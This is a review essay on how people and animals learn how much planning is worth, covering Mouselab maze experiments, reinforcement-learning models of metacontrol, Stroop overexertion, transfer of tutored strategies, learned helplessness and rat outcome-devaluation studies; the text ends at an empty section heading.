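The spider maze grew out of research on how people choose between apartments. In that research, psychologists used a method called Mouselab, which shows the rent, size and location of each apartment only when the participant clicks on them. The clicks record what the person considers and in what order. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* (Jain, Callaway and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to plans of several steps.

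### The Mouselab task

In the usual layout, the spider starts at the centre of a web. It moves left, up or right, takes a second step in the same direction, and then turns left or right. There are six possible routes through twelve locations, and each location hides a gain or a loss. Participants can click on a location to reveal its amount for a fee, but clicking doesn't collect the amount. They click as often as they like and then move the spider with the arrow keys. Their score is the sum of the amounts along the route minus the fees.

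Jain and colleagues treat each click as one planning operation, in which a person imagines going to the location she clicks on. The rewards change from trial to trial, so a person who did well by going left last time has no reason to go left again, and anyone who doesn't click is guessing. The useful thing to learn is how much clicking helps, so a person's clicks are a fairly direct measure of her metacontrol policy. But because the maze contains no habit worth following, an experimenter can find out that someone plans too little, but not whether she does so because she trusts an old cached value.

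### Planning more where it pays

He and colleagues recruited 208 people online and randomly assigned 52 to each of four versions of the maze. Each version used either the large amounts introduced earlier (−1000 to 100) or the small ones (−6 to 6), and deducted either 1 or 5 points per click. After minimal instructions and a quiz, participants played 35 trials of their version and earned 0.2 cents for each point in their final score. He and colleagues predicted that clicking would increase over the trials when the amounts were large and decrease when they were small.

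| Hidden amounts | Points deducted per click | Average clicks per trial | Trend over 35 trials | People analysed | People excluded because they never clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 | 5.58 | Rising | 50 | 2 |
| Large | 1 | 5.69 | Rising | 46 | 6 |
| Small | 5 | 0.64 | Falling | 47 | 5 |
| Small | 1 | 2.59 | Falling | 50 | 2 |

All four trends were statistically significant and went in the predicted direction. The fee made a clear difference only with the small amounts, where people who paid 1 point clicked about four times as often as people who paid 5. With the large amounts, a first click is worth much more than either fee.

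When the amounts were small and each click deducted 5 points, people planned slightly too much. They averaged 0.64 clicks per trial, but the right number is zero in the whole maze, just as it is at a single fork, because no click adds more than 2 points on average.

People who paid 1 point a click seem to have erred in the other direction, by planning too little. When He and Lieder reanalysed these data in 2023, they found that people for whom planning had little benefit ended up planning less than the best strategy requires. This shortfall must come from the people who paid 1 point, since nobody can click fewer than zero times. He and Lieder suspect that something the points don't measure, such as the effort of planning, discouraged these people. Even a slight effort could have been enough, because clicking once on every trial gains only 1 point per trial after the fee, or 7 cents over the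 whole session. These people may therefore not have planned too little once effort is counted as well as the fee.

People also differed widely. He and colleagues tested each participant's clicks for a trend and found that 78 of the 193 people moved significantly in the predicted direction, 90 showed no significant trend, and 25, whom they call maladaptive, moved in the opposite direction. Seventeen of the 25 faced the large amounts and clicked less and less, as if they had learned that planning was hardly worthwhile. But the label is based only on the direction of change, so it doesn't distinguish someone who gives up from someone who starts by revealing all twelve amounts and discovers that eight are enough.

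The other eight clicked more and more for small amounts at 1 point, which may have been an improvement if they started from zero. Their learning rate in the best-fitting model averaged 0.025, compared with 0.006 for people who adapted well, and He and colleagues suggest that these eight kept overshooting the right amount of planning. Learning too fast would be the opposite of keeping an outdated estimate. The evidence is weak because it comes from only eight people and there was no such difference in the other three versions.

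### The people who never clicked

Fifteen people never clicked, and we can work out which versions they were in by subtracting the number of people analysed in each version from the 52 assigned to it. Five of them were playing for small amounts at 5 points a click, where never clicking is the best policy. These five may not have been trying, or they may have understood the maze better than anyone else in their group.

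Another eight people faced the large amounts. A route passes through three locations, each with a one in five chance of hiding −1000, so someone who guesses will hit at least one −1000 on 49 per cent of trials, or about 17 times in the session. An agent that tracks what it earns without planning would have learned from these losses, but one that updates its estimate of the value of planning only when it plans would not. These eight people may therefore have started with a low estimate that they never tested.

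Some people may also have simply been trying to finish quickly. Guessing loses 600 points per trial on average, which over 35 trials would amount to a bonus of minus $42, though presumably nobody had to pay that. A route earns at most 300 points, so people whose scores are several thousand points below zero have little reason to keep trying, and the quickest way to collect the base pay of $1.50 is to keep pressing the arrow keys. The Mouselab software can record response times, which could help to separate people who hesitated before moving from people who rushed through.

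Including the 15 excluded participants would hardly change the main result. If we count each of them as zero clicks, the averages drop to 5.4 and 5.0 for large amounts and to 0.6 and 2.5 for small amounts. The exclusions matter more for the claim that people can learn to undervalue planning, because removing everyone who never plans also removes anyone who undervalues it so much that they have stopped planning.

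### Which learning rule fits best

He and colleagues fitted eight models to the number of clicks each person made on each trial. Four adjust the policy directly by REINFORCE, and four are versions of the Learned Value of Computation. Some versions of each include internal rewards for useful information, and some include a separate decision about when to stop. A REINFORCE model fitted best for 137 of the 193 people. The most successful single model, REINFORCE with internal rewards, best described an estimated 25 per cent of people. But across all eight models, the versions with internal rewards did no better than those without, and a separate stopping decision made the fit worse for most people.

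All eight of these models learn, so the comparison couldn't identify people who don't. He and Lieder's 2023 analysis compared 86 models, including some that don't learn and some that only form mental habits. It also used data from another experiment, in which people had to learn where in the maze to look first. REINFORCE models best described about 41 per cent of the 382 participants, models without learning 34 per cent, the Learned Value of Computation 20 per cent and models of mental habits 6 per cent. Only 224 people, or 59 per cent, showed a detectable change in how they planned, and a model without learning still best described a quarter of them.

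Both studies found that REINFORCE describes more people than the Learned Value of Computation does, and that most people don't seem to make a separate decision about stopping. But REINFORCE's lead is much smaller in the later study. In 2022, it led by 77 to 23 per cent. For the people in the same experiment who showed learning, the 2023 analysis puts REINFORCE at 50 per cent, the Learned Value of Computation at 40 and mental habits at 10. For that group, REINFORCE also did slightly better without internal rewards than with them. Across both experiments, internal rewards clearly improved the fit for 104 of the 224 learners and clearly worsened it for another 104.

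Both comparisons used the same clicks, so these differences must come from the analysis. The 2022 models had to predict only how many clicks a person made, whereas the 2023 models also had to predict where the person clicked. For the later comparison, He and Lieder included only people who had shown some learning.

Which of the two rules people learn by affects how they respond to a shift. If they learn by REINFORCE, those who have settled on not clicking should be slow to start again when large amounts appear. However, the best of 86 models can still describe people poorly. When He and Lieder ran their two best models on the maze, the models didn't reduce their clicking as much as people did where planning had little benefit. In an environment where looking at the nearest locations first was the best approach, the models also learned to do so less often than people did.

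REINFORCE changes a strategy in small steps, which fits the gradual change in the average number of clicks in the 2022 experiment. But the average would also change gradually if each person switched suddenly at a different time. Jain and colleagues worked out which of 79 planning strategies, including not planning at all, each person had most probably used on each trial. People tended to keep the strategy they had just used. When they switched, they were no more likely to move to a similar strategy than to a very different one. Someone who can change her whole approach at once might recover from a change in the environment much faster than REINFORCE predicts.

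### Discovering an unfamiliar strategy

People also have to learn which thoughts are worth having. In *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies*, He and Lieder (2024) designed a maze whose best strategy hardly anyone could have known beforehand. On every trial, exactly one branch began with a gain, and that branch had +50 hidden at one of its two ends and −50 at the other. Each click deducted 1 point at the nearest locations, 3 at the middle ones and 30 at the outermost.

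The best strategy is to click on the nearest locations until it is clear which branch begins with the gain, then spend 30 points to reveal one end of that branch. The player goes to that end if it shows +50 and to the other end if it shows −50. This guarantees the 50 points, leaving 20 after the click is deducted, whereas guessing between the two ends would earn nothing on average.

Of the 420 people recruited, 378 completed all 120 trials. He and Lieder excluded the 29 who never clicked, to filter out inattentive participants, and analysed the remaining 349. Those excluded were about 8 per cent of the people who finished, much the same share as in the 2022 experiment. This time never clicking was always a mistake, so all 29 planned too little, whether or not they were inattentive.

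The share of people using the best strategy rose from 0.8 per cent on the first trial to 28.6 per cent on the last. About 71 per cent were still not using it after 120 trials, even though the rules of the environment had never changed. He and Lieder had told participants what score the best strategy could achieve, so they could see that they were falling short, but not why.

Most of them had still learned something. A model without learning best described only about 10 per cent of people. Among the models that allow for change, REINFORCE best described 61 per cent and mental habits 39 per cent. Surprisingly, 21 of the 121 people in the mental-habit group had revealed every amount early on, worked out how the maze was built and then adopted the best strategy. Only 15 of the other 228 people learned this way. He and Lieder suspect that the mental-habit model fitted these 21 only because they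 hardly changed their behaviour afterwards.

With the usual twelve locations, revealing everything uses 192 points. The expensive click alone then gains 20 points per trial, which recovers the 192 points within ten trials. Someone who had learned elsewhere that clicks waste points would probably not reveal everything.

In 2025 He and Lieder returned to the same 349 people to find out what set them apart. They extended REINFORCE with three mechanisms, alone and in combination:

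- internal rewards for useful information;
- a personal value of effort, which makes a click more or less unpleasant than its fee alone;
- an explicit estimate, after every click, of the return from stopping now.

Models fitted about 70 per cent of people better when they included internal rewards, a personal value of effort or an explicit estimate of the return from stopping. An estimated 30 per cent of people used internal rewards, 35 per cent a personal value of effort and 9 per cent the explicit estimate. People who used internal rewards averaged 1.87 clicks per trial, against 1.25 for the rest, and scored slightly better. The same comparison for a personal value of effort gave almost the same figures. People who estimated the return from stopping clicked least and scored −7.8 points per trial, against −2.5 for everyone else.

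He and Lieder sorted people into these groups by their clicks, so someone who rarely clicks, for any reason, may end up in the group whose model stops early. The grouping therefore doesn't show that people stop too early because they keep asking themselves whether to stop. The differences in score are also less certain than they look, because the tests must have counted each trial as a separate observation. The reported test statistics lie between 38 and 58 million, whereas a comparison of 349 people can't yield more than about 30,000. A person's trials resemble one another, so treating them as independent overstates how reliable a small difference is.

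Another problem with He and Lieder's benchmark of 1.67 planning operations for the best strategy is that it seems to leave out the expensive click. If the maze has three branches, 1.67 is exactly the average number of clicks on the nearest locations, because the first click finds the right branch a third of the time and a second click is enough to identify it otherwise. With the expensive click, the best strategy would average 2.67 clicks, and every group in the study would have planned too little on average, even those that He and Lieder describe as close to the optimum.

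None of the three mechanisms made the models learn as fast as people. He and Lieder had proposed in 2024 that the models lack sudden insight and active learning (deliberately searching for information about how the task works).

### How clicking may change planning

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that observing decisions in this way might change them. In *Revealing human planning strategies with eye-tracking*, Callaway, Yu and Mattar (2024) call the click method heavy-handed. They think people probably plan differently in the maze than in the real world. Callaway has some authority here because he helped develop the method.

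One reason for concern is that the score on the screen in the 2022 experiment changed after every click and every move. Participants immediately saw how much each click lowered their score, but they never saw what they would have earned without it. A driver thinking about her route has no such running total. The display might teach people to plan less than they would learn to without it. Or it might have the opposite effect, because seeing the score change at every step may prompt people to consider whether to plan when they would normally just act.

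Callaway and his co-authors had participants reveal amounts by looking at them instead of clicking. Participants saw eleven locations in a circle, linked by arrows, and each amount was visible only while they looked at it. The amounts and links changed on every trial, and participants had 15 seconds to plan and move. Looking took time but didn't reduce their score. The 28 people analysed chose the best route on 63 per cent of trials and earned 75 per cent of the available points. Before their first move, they looked an average of 1.55 times at each location one step away and 0.26 times at each location five steps away, the farthest distance.

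Callaway and colleagues argue that looking up a number can count as planning, because much everyday planning involves looking things up, for instance in maps and calendars. The same defence applies to clicks. Participants in their experiment had little reason to look far ahead, since someone who always moved to the best adjacent location would have earned 73 per cent of the available points. The experiment also didn't vary how much planning was worth, so we still don't know whether people adjust their glances to the value of planning as they adjust their clicks.

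### One environment per person

In the 2022 experiment each person stayed in the same version of the maze throughout, and in the 2024 experiment the rules were the same on every trial. People arrive with some metacontrol policy from the rest of their lives, so entering the laboratory is in a sense a change of environment. At first, participants in the 2022 experiment clicked less for large amounts than they did later, and more for small amounts. We would expect this pattern if people need time to adjust and have no particular bias against planning.

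But nobody had measured the policies participants arrived with, or knew how long they had held them. To test whether people who have learned not to click are slow to react when −1000 appears in the maze, an experimenter would have to train them on small amounts, then switch to large ones without changing the fee. The experimenter could then compare their clicks after the switch with those of people who had played for large amounts from the start.

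## Experiments on what people carry over when conditions change

In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment, but with spaceships instead of a maze. They trained one group of people in conditions where planning had little benefit and another where it had more. Then they moved both groups to the same new conditions without telling them that anything had changed.

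### Spaceships that repeat or alternate

On each trial, participants saw one of two pairs of spaceships and had 1.5 seconds to choose a ship. In each pair, one ship always flew to a red planet and the other to a purple one. An alien on each planet gave them between 0 and 9 points, and the amounts drifted over time. Participants had practised extensively beforehand, so they knew which ship went where.

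Suppose someone flies to the red planet and earns 8 points. If she sees the same pair of ships next, she can take the same ship again without thinking about planets. If she sees the other pair, her cached values for those ships date from the last time she used them, so she does better to work out which one flies to the red planet. This simple kind of planning helps more often when the pairs alternate. Held and colleagues checked this by simulating 500 agents in each condition. The agents that planned more earned more when the pairs mostly alternated (a correlation of 0.17), but not detectably more when the pairs mostly repeated (0.04). Even when the pairs mostly alternated, planning accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in earnings.

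The 140 people analysed were psychology students. For 125 trials, 69 of them saw the same pair as on the previous trial 80 per cent of the time, while for the other 71 the pair changed 80 per cent of the time. Both groups then played another 125 trials in which the pair was equally likely to repeat or change. To measure planning in this second phase, Held and colleagues fitted a model that mixes planned values with cached ones:

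$$Q_{\text{net}} = w\,Q_{\text{planned}} + (1-w)\,Q_{\text{cached}}$$

The weight $w$ is 1 for someone who only plans and 0 for someone who only uses cached values. It averaged 0.67 in the group trained on repetitions and 0.79 in the group trained on alternations. This is a modest difference of 0.4 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one trained on alternations would have the higher weight about 61 per cent of the time, assuming roughly normal distributions.

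We can't tell from this which group made a mistake. The change made planning more useful for the people trained on repetitions and less useful for the people trained on alternations. If everyone was slow to adjust, the first group planned too little and the second too much. Let $w_0$ be the average weight of people who have had an equal mix from the start. The gap between the groups then has two parts:

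$$0.79 - 0.67 = (0.79 - w_0) + (w_0 - 0.67)$$

The gap combines extra planning by the alternation group and missing planning by the repetition group. Held and colleagues had no group with an equal mix throughout, so $w_0$, the amount of planning such a group would show, is unknown. The whole gap comes from the repetition group if $w_0$ is 0.79, and from the alternation group if it is 0.67. Even $w_0$ would only measure how much people normally plan, which may not be the best amount.

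Held and colleagues compared the groups' weights, not their earnings, so the experiment doesn't show that either group lost points because of how it chose. The participants also had little reason to care about points, because they received course credit and no bonus.

We also don't know how long the difference lasted. Held and colleagues fitted one weight per person to all 125 test trials, so a gap of 0.24 that disappeared halfway through would produce about the same result as a gap of 0.12 that never closed. They suggest a longer test phase to find out whether people unlearn what they learned. They compared separate groups partly because earlier work in their laboratory suggests that people learn such settings slowly and may find them hard to unlearn.

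People who plan should return to a planet that has just given a large reward whichever pair of ships they see next, while people who rely on cached values should do so mainly when the same pair comes up again. Held and colleagues expected the two groups to differ in this respect, but a simpler analysis of these choices detected no difference. The result therefore depends on the fitted model.

The same model also suggests that people trained on repetitions were more inclined to choose a ship again regardless of what it had earned. Part of what they carried over may therefore have been a habit of repeating choices rather than a low opinion of planning. Practice at switching may also have mattered. During training, the alternation group had to switch between pairs about 100 times and the repetition group only about 25 times. People had 1.5 seconds per choice, and those with more practice at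 switching may have been quicker at working out the right ship. If so, planning would have been easier for them, and they would have been right to do more of it. Tiredness is a less likely explanation, since the group with the more demanding training planned more.

Finally, people can use their knowledge of the ships without planning at the moment of choice. Someone who finds 8 points on the red planet could immediately raise her values for both ships that fly there, and would then not need to plan on the next trial. Held and colleagues propose using brain imaging to distinguish this kind of updating from looking ahead.

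### Two signs that effort pays

In *Learning to Overexert Cognitive Control in a Stroop Task* (Bustamante, Lieder and colleagues, 2021), people lost money by applying what they had learned. The words and ink colours never matched, and on each trial participants could name the ink colour, as in the usual Stroop task, or read the word, which is easier. Only one of the two earned points, and participants had to discover which by trial and error.

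Naming ink colors requires cognitive control but no planning. The experiment is still relevant because it tests the additive rule of the Learned Value of Control model, and people who judged the value of planning by such a rule could make the same kind of mistake.

In the first 160 trials, certain ink colours signalled that naming the ink would be rewarded. In the next 160, certain words did so. Suppose blue ink and the word RED were two of these signals. Participants had never seen them together. In the following 200 trials, RED sometimes appeared in blue ink, and then reading the word was rewarded instead. The additive rule that kept the driver from planning when both of her routes were closed leads to too much effort here, because two signs that effort is rewarded add up to a stronger one.

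Bustamante and colleagues divided 30 people into three groups of ten. In all three groups, both signals appeared together on 20 per cent of the final 200 trials, and naming the ink was the right choice on exactly half of all trials. The groups differed in how often only one signal appeared when naming the ink was the right choice.

| Trials with a single signal | Odds of wrongly naming the ink when both signals appeared, relative to the first group | Drop in drift rate from the group above (95 per cent interval) |
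|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 1 | – |
| 20 per cent | About 1.8 | 0.15 to 0.86 |
| 50 per cent | About 4.5 | 0.05 to 0.76 |

The odds are approximate because they follow from a rounded slope, which Bustamante and colleagues report as 0.03 on a logarithmic scale for each percentage point. The drift rate comes from a model of how quickly people gather evidence for the rewarded response. It fell from group to group and had almost reversed in the last, so people in that group were about as strongly drawn to naming the ink as to reading the word.

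In all of these errors, participants exerted too much control. They did the harder task when the easier one would have earned them 10 points, worth 5 cents. Laziness or fatigue would have produced the opposite mistake. Groups with more single-signal trials earned less per minute.

People corrected themselves, but slowly. Over the 40 trials in which both signals appeared, the odds of a wrong choice fell by about three quarters. Errors were still elevated at the end, even though participants saw after every response whether they had earned anything.

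Outdated learning doesn't fully explain the differences between the groups. In the second and third groups, a single signal still meant that naming the ink would be rewarded, so participants kept relearning the old lesson while trying to learn the exception. A better test of what they carried over from training compares trials with both signals to trials with colours and words that had been neutral in training. Reading the word was rewarded in both kinds of trial, but the odds of wrongly naming the ink were about twice as high with both signals. This comparison combines all three groups, so it doesn't completely separate old lessons from new ones either.

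Participants in groups with more single-signal trials also wrongly named the ink more often on the neutral trials, a result that Bustamante and colleagues' model had not predicted. The neutral trials shared no colours or words with the single-signal trials, and effort was rewarded equally often in every group. Bustamante and colleagues suggest that people learn how much effort is worth in a situation as a whole faster than they learn what each signal means. When changed to learn this way, their model reproduces the result, but they made the change after seeing the data, and they recommend repeating the experiment with more people. If they are right, someone who learns that effort is worthwhile on one kind of problem may start to put too much effort into others in the same setting.

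### Too little effort by the same rule

An additive rule can also produce too little control, and Bustamante and colleagues think it did so in a Stroop experiment that Krebs, Boehler and Woldorff published in 2010. Participants always had to name the ink colour, and they earned money for doing so with some colours but not others. The words never predicted whether a trial would earn money, but when the word and ink didn't match, people performed worse if the word named a rewarded colour.

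Suppose people earn money for correctly naming green ink but not red ink. When the word GREEN appears in green ink, reading the word gives the right answer, so people can earn the reward without control. In simulations, the Learned Value of Control model learned from such trials to assign a lower value to control when the word GREEN is present. It then applied too little control when GREEN appeared in blue ink, where control is necessary.

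Bustamante and colleagues accept that this evidence isn't conclusive. People tend to avoid demanding tasks anyway, so too little control may have a simpler cause, such as low motivation. Alternatively, people hoping for green ink may find the word GREEN especially distracting, and would then perform worse even if they applied as much control as usual. In the later experiment, participants openly chose between an easy and a hard task, so there is less doubt about what they were trying to do.

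### Strategies taught by a tutor

People can also carry over planning strategies they have been taught. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (Callaway, Jain and colleagues, 2022), a computer tutor taught people how to plan in the spider maze. In this version, the possible gains and losses grew with distance, from at most 4 points on the first step to as much as 48 on the last, and each click deducted 1 point. The best strategy is to look at the final locations first and stop as soon as one shows +48.

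The tutor gave feedback on how participants planned, regardless of the outcome of their moves. After a poor click, it made them wait and highlighted the locations they should have inspected. If they moved without planning, they had to wait 42 seconds. After ten practice trials, participants took a test without the tutor. Callaway and colleagues scored them on a scale from 0 (choosing routes at random) to 100 (using the best strategy or a close approximation to it).

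| Test | With the tutor | Practice without feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same maze | 94.4 | 77.0 | 17.4 |
| Planning flights, straight after training | 74.6 | 57.5 | 17.1 |
| Planning flights, a day later | 81.2 | 57.6 | 23.6 |
| Planning a road trip | 52.2 | 43.9 | 8.3 |

In the flight task, participants routed an aeroplane through five airports instead of moving a spider three steps, and they lost 3 points for each click. The largest amounts were still at the end, so the strategy they had learned still worked well. Participants kept the full benefit of the tutor, even after a day's delay. About one in six did not return on the second day, but this proportion was similar in all groups.

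The road trip looked quite different from the maze. Participants typed city names into a search engine to find hotel prices, and paid 25 cents for every second they spent. The trip had to end in a city with an airport. One airport hotel always charged $100, and the others charged $320 to $380. Hotels elsewhere charged $130 to $145. Each search took only four seconds, or $1, plus typing time, so it was well worth checking the airport hotels first, just as it had been worth checking the final locations in the maze.

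On the road trip task, the tutor's benefit in points was about half what it had been in the original maze, though scores from such different tasks are hard to compare. In standard deviations, the benefit fell from 0.59 to 0.18. By the end of training, almost everyone who had worked with the tutor looked at the final locations first, but on the road trip they checked an airport hotel first on only 46 per cent of trials. People who had practised without feedback did so on 39 per cent of trials, and people who had watched a video about making plans instead did so on 24 per cent.

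So people often failed to apply a strategy that would have saved them money, even though Callaway and colleagues had asked them, just before the road-trip task, what they had learned in the maze and how they could use it to plan a road trip. The researchers expect even less transfer in real life, where nobody presents the two tasks side by side.

Yet in a further experiment, people kept using the strategy in an environment where it was no longer especially effective, though persisting did little harm because it wasn't especially ineffective either. Callaway and colleagues conclude that people find it hard to tell where the strategy helps, and that this problem needs solving before anyone uses such tutors outside the laboratory.

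The tutor mainly changed where people looked, and Callaway and colleagues stress that people made better decisions without thinking harder. We therefore learn more from the experiments about how people plan after a change than about whether they think planning is worthwhile. But the two are connected, because someone who doesn't carry a good planning strategy over gets less out of planning, so it may be reasonable for her to plan less.

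### Separate rules for separate places

People could avoid much harmful carry-over if they learned a separate rule for each environment and recognized which one they were in. In *Environment-sensitive generalization and exploration strategies*, Goetmaeckers, Wu and colleagues tested whether people do this when they search for rewards. Participants looked for truffles by clicking on squares in a 15-by-15 grid. In one forest, neighbouring squares held similar amounts, so a good find meant there were probably more truffles nearby. In the other, amounts varied much more over short distances. The forests had backgrounds in different shades of green.

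For their third experiment, they recruited 97 people. Participants alternated between the forests and then took an unannounced test. They saw a grid with only two squares uncovered and estimated the amount in a third. Two squares are too few to tell whether a grid is smooth or rough, so the background colour was the only useful clue. Participants relied more on the nearest uncovered square when they saw the background of the smooth forest. Within about half an hour, they had linked a way of generalizing to a colour.

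The test measured how far people generalized from what they saw, not how much they thought about it, so it doesn't show that they can do the same with planning. It also didn't test what happens when a familiar forest changes. Not everyone adapted, and Goetmaeckers and colleagues suggest that some participants may have treated the two forests as one environment. Adapting didn't obviously help either, since people who generalized more strongly in the smooth forest than in the rough one tended to earn slightly less.

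If people do attach rules about planning to cues, a driver who becomes a courier could learn to plan in the van and still drive home from habit in her own car. But this would hurt her on the evening the bridge closes, because the familiar road would trigger the rule that planning isn't worthwhile. The participants who chose between spaceships had much the same problem, because the ships and planets looked the same before and after the change and gave them no cue that they needed a different rule.

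### Learning that nothing helps

Planning is useless if every action leads to the same result. Animals and people who have experienced this may keep behaving as if their actions made no difference, even after conditions change. Rigoli, Pezzulo and Dolan (2016), in *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour*, describe the classic experiment, in which dogs received electric shocks. One group could end the shocks by pressing a lever. A second group received the same shocks at the same times but had no control over them. Both groups were later in a new environment where they could avoid shocks by jumping, but only the first group learned to do so.

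In the model that Rigoli and colleagues propose, an animal measures its control over a situation by the difference between the values of its best and worst actions:

$$D = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Suppose a shock is worth −1. If pressing a lever always prevents it and doing nothing never does, $D$ is 1. If the lever prevents it one time in five, $D$ is 0.2. If the shock fails to come one time in five whatever the animal does, $D$ is 0, and the animal gains nothing by thinking about which action to choose.

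The animal also has a general belief about control, $G$, which it carries from one situation to the next. After each trial, $G$ moves part of the way towards $D$. With a learning rate of 0.1, for example, an animal that starts with $G = 1$ and has no control on 20 trials in a row ends with $G$ at about 0.12. $G$ is still about 0.12 when the animal enters a new place where it has full control. In the model, a low $G$ makes goal-directed action less likely and an innate reaction such as freezing more likely, and an animal that freezes doesn't find out that jumping works.

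Mancinelli, Roiser and Dayan (2021), in *Internality and the internalisation of failure*, mention a reason why such behaviour might make sense. Exploring an uncontrollable environment is a waste of effort, because the animal couldn't reliably use anything it found. The mistake is to assume that a new environment is uncontrollable too. An animal that assumes this is in a learning trap, like someone who has given up planning.

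But the dogs may have failed to jump without holding any false belief about control. Rigoli and colleagues report a rival explanation, in which uncontrollable shocks make animals more fearful and freezing then interferes with other actions. Learning to jump also doesn't require planning, since an animal could learn it by trial and error. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a failure to try can spread to new places than that animals undervalue planning.

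In people, the effect seems to depend on how they explain their failures. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025) write in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* that people may attribute a failure to a cause that is lasting or temporary, and that affects their whole life or only one part of it. Someone who learns that her actions make no difference in one context will not necessarily assume the same in another. For example, a student who thinks she failed because of one unfair examiner has no reason to stop preparing for other exams.

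Tafet and Ortiz Alonso also discuss learned controllability, the opposite effect. People and animals who have controlled a source of stress suffer less from later stress they can't control. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso hypothesize that therapists could teach this sense of control to people with depression. Such training could presumably also lead people to keep looking for a way out where there is none.

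### Rewarding effort itself

A liking for effort may spread from one task to another, as helplessness can. According to Robert Eisenberger's theory of learned industriousness, which *Training Willpower* reviews, the feeling of effort becomes rewarding in itself when reward has often followed it. Someone who has learned that hard tasks bring large rewards would then expect more reward from any hard task, including one she has never tried. Eisenberger and his colleagues tested the idea in training studies with animals and people from the 1970s to the 1990s.

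*The pleasure of effort* recounts early experiments in which rats and children worked harder and persisted longer on a task if they had previously been rewarded for a hard task rather than an easy one. But people rewarded for a hard task also learn that they are good at it, and this alone might encourage them. More recent experiments therefore reward people for their effort during memory tasks, measured from their heart and circulation, regardless of how well they perform. This also makes people more willing to take on demanding tasks afterwards.

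*Breaking Procrastination Down* reports an experiment in which some people received positive feedback as they completed parts of a task. They found their effort more rewarding than people without this feedback did, but they didn't report making more effort.

None of these experiments measured planning. If the theory also holds for planning, people who have often benefited from thinking hard would keep doing it even when it doesn't help. This over-planning could affect more situations than a rule tied to particular cues would, because every hard problem feels effortful.

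### When carry-over leads to under-planning

People who carry over a low estimate of planning do too little of it, and people who carry over a high one do too much, but the two errors don't arise equally easily. Suppose that after a change, a person's estimate lies somewhere between the old net value of planning and the new one, and that $\lambda$ is the weight she still gives to the old value:

$$\hat{N} = \lambda N_{\text{old}} + (1-\lambda) N_{\text{new}}$$

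For the driver, planning loses 2 minutes on an ordinary evening and saves 23 when the bridge is closed. If she is used to an open bridge and it closes, she estimates that planning saves $23 - 25\lambda$ minutes. She fails to plan only if $\lambda$ is at least 0.92, which means she has hardly adjusted. If she is used to a closed bridge and it reopens, her estimate is $25\lambda - 2$, and she plans needlessly as long as $\lambda$ is above 0.08. Over-planning therefore lasts far longer for her than under-planning, but it loses her only 2 minutes an evening instead of 23.

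People under-plan more easily when planning used to waste a lot of time and now saves only a little. If planning used to lose someone 10 minutes and now saves her 2, she fails to plan as long as the carry-over $\lambda$ is at least 1/6, but she loses only 2 minutes each time. In general, a little carry-over is enough to cause mistakes that lose little time compared with what planning used to save or waste, while larger mistakes require an estimate that has barely changed.

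The limited evidence from these experiments is consistent with this. The people who chose between spaceships had little to gain or lose from planning, and the people who kept using the tutor's strategy lost little by doing so. The clearest loss of reward comes from the Stroop experiment, where people put in too much effort. The additive rule gave them a wrong estimate for a combination they had never seen, so they started with a large error instead of the small remainder of an earlier one.

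The evidence from people for under-planning is weaker. The group trained on repetitions may have planned too little, but we can't tell without knowing how much people plan when the pairs have been mixed from the start. The poor performance in Krebs and colleagues' experiment and the behaviour of the dogs can both be explained without a low estimate of what effort or planning is worth. The people who forgot the tutor's strategy on the road trip planned badly because they carried over too little.

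## Outdated behaviour that has other causes

Rats that have long practised pressing a lever for food often keep pressing it after the food has made them ill. Researchers usually call this a habit and explain it by cached values, which let the rat press without thinking about the food. The rat may have learned that planning isn't worthwhile, but several other explanations predict the same behaviour. Some artificial agents also keep heading for a reward that has shrunk, even though they plan before every action.

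### The outcome-devaluation test

Rats first learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then removes the lever, feeds the rats pellets and makes them ill, for example by injecting lithium chloride. Rats in a control group get the pellets and the illness at separate times, so they don't connect the two. When the lever comes back, it no longer delivers food, so the rats can't learn to press less by eating pellets they earn. After moderate training, rats that connect the pellets with illness press much less than the control group, but after long training they press about as much.

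Experimenters also offer the pellets without the lever. The rats refuse them, even after long training, so they have learned that the food is bad. It seems they could have planned correctly at the lever but didn't.

If a rat keeps pressing the lever because of a learned metacontrol policy, its past experience of planning should affect how soon it stops. Of two rats with identical practice at the lever, the one that has learned in similar surroundings that planning is worthwhile should stop sooner. None of the rival accounts below predicts this difference.

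The effect is also less well established in people than in rats. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* that attempts to replicate it in humans have failed.

### Cached values that look certain

Keramati and colleagues simulated rats whose food lost its value after either 40 or 240 training trials. Their model estimates the benefit of planning from the spread of cached values, not from experience of planning. After 40 trials, the cached values of pressing and not pressing the lever still overlapped, so the rats were still planning. When the food lost its value, they immediately stopped favouring the lever and pressed it only half the time. The rats trained for 240 trials had stopped planning after about 100, and they kept pressing after the food lost its value. Their cached value for pressing was still high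 because they hadn't touched the lever while the food was making them ill.

We can't tell which explanation is right from the delay before these simulated rats plan again, because a learned metacontrol policy that tracks the rewards of acting without planning would recover in much the same way.

A task with two levers is more informative. One lever delivers pellets and the other delivers a sugar solution that rats like equally well. As long as nothing changes, planning can't improve a rat's choice, because both levers are worth the same. A rat that learns the value of planning from its results should therefore give up planning, just as it would with one lever. In Keramati and colleagues' model, a rat keeps planning because its cached values for the two levers continue to overlap.

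Keramati and colleagues know of only one experiment in which rats could choose freely between two such levers. Even after extensive training, those rats immediately pressed less for the food that had lost its value. This is evidence against a metacontrol policy learned purely from results in that task, though the rats could have started the task with a higher estimate of the value of planning. The result also only weakly supports an explanation based on confident cached values. A rat that divides its presses between two levers may never form a strong habit of pressing either, and Zhang and colleagues reproduce the result with a model in which the animal doesn't decide whether to plan. Repeating the experiment with two foods that rats don't like equally would help. Keramati and colleagues predict that well-trained rats would then keep pressing for the food they had preferred after it had lost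 its value.

At a fork in a maze, rats often pause and look from one arm to the other before they choose, and they do this less after long training. If these pauses reflect planning, as Keramati and colleagues think, well-trained rats do plan less. That fits both a learned metacontrol policy and confident cached values.

### Habits that store no values

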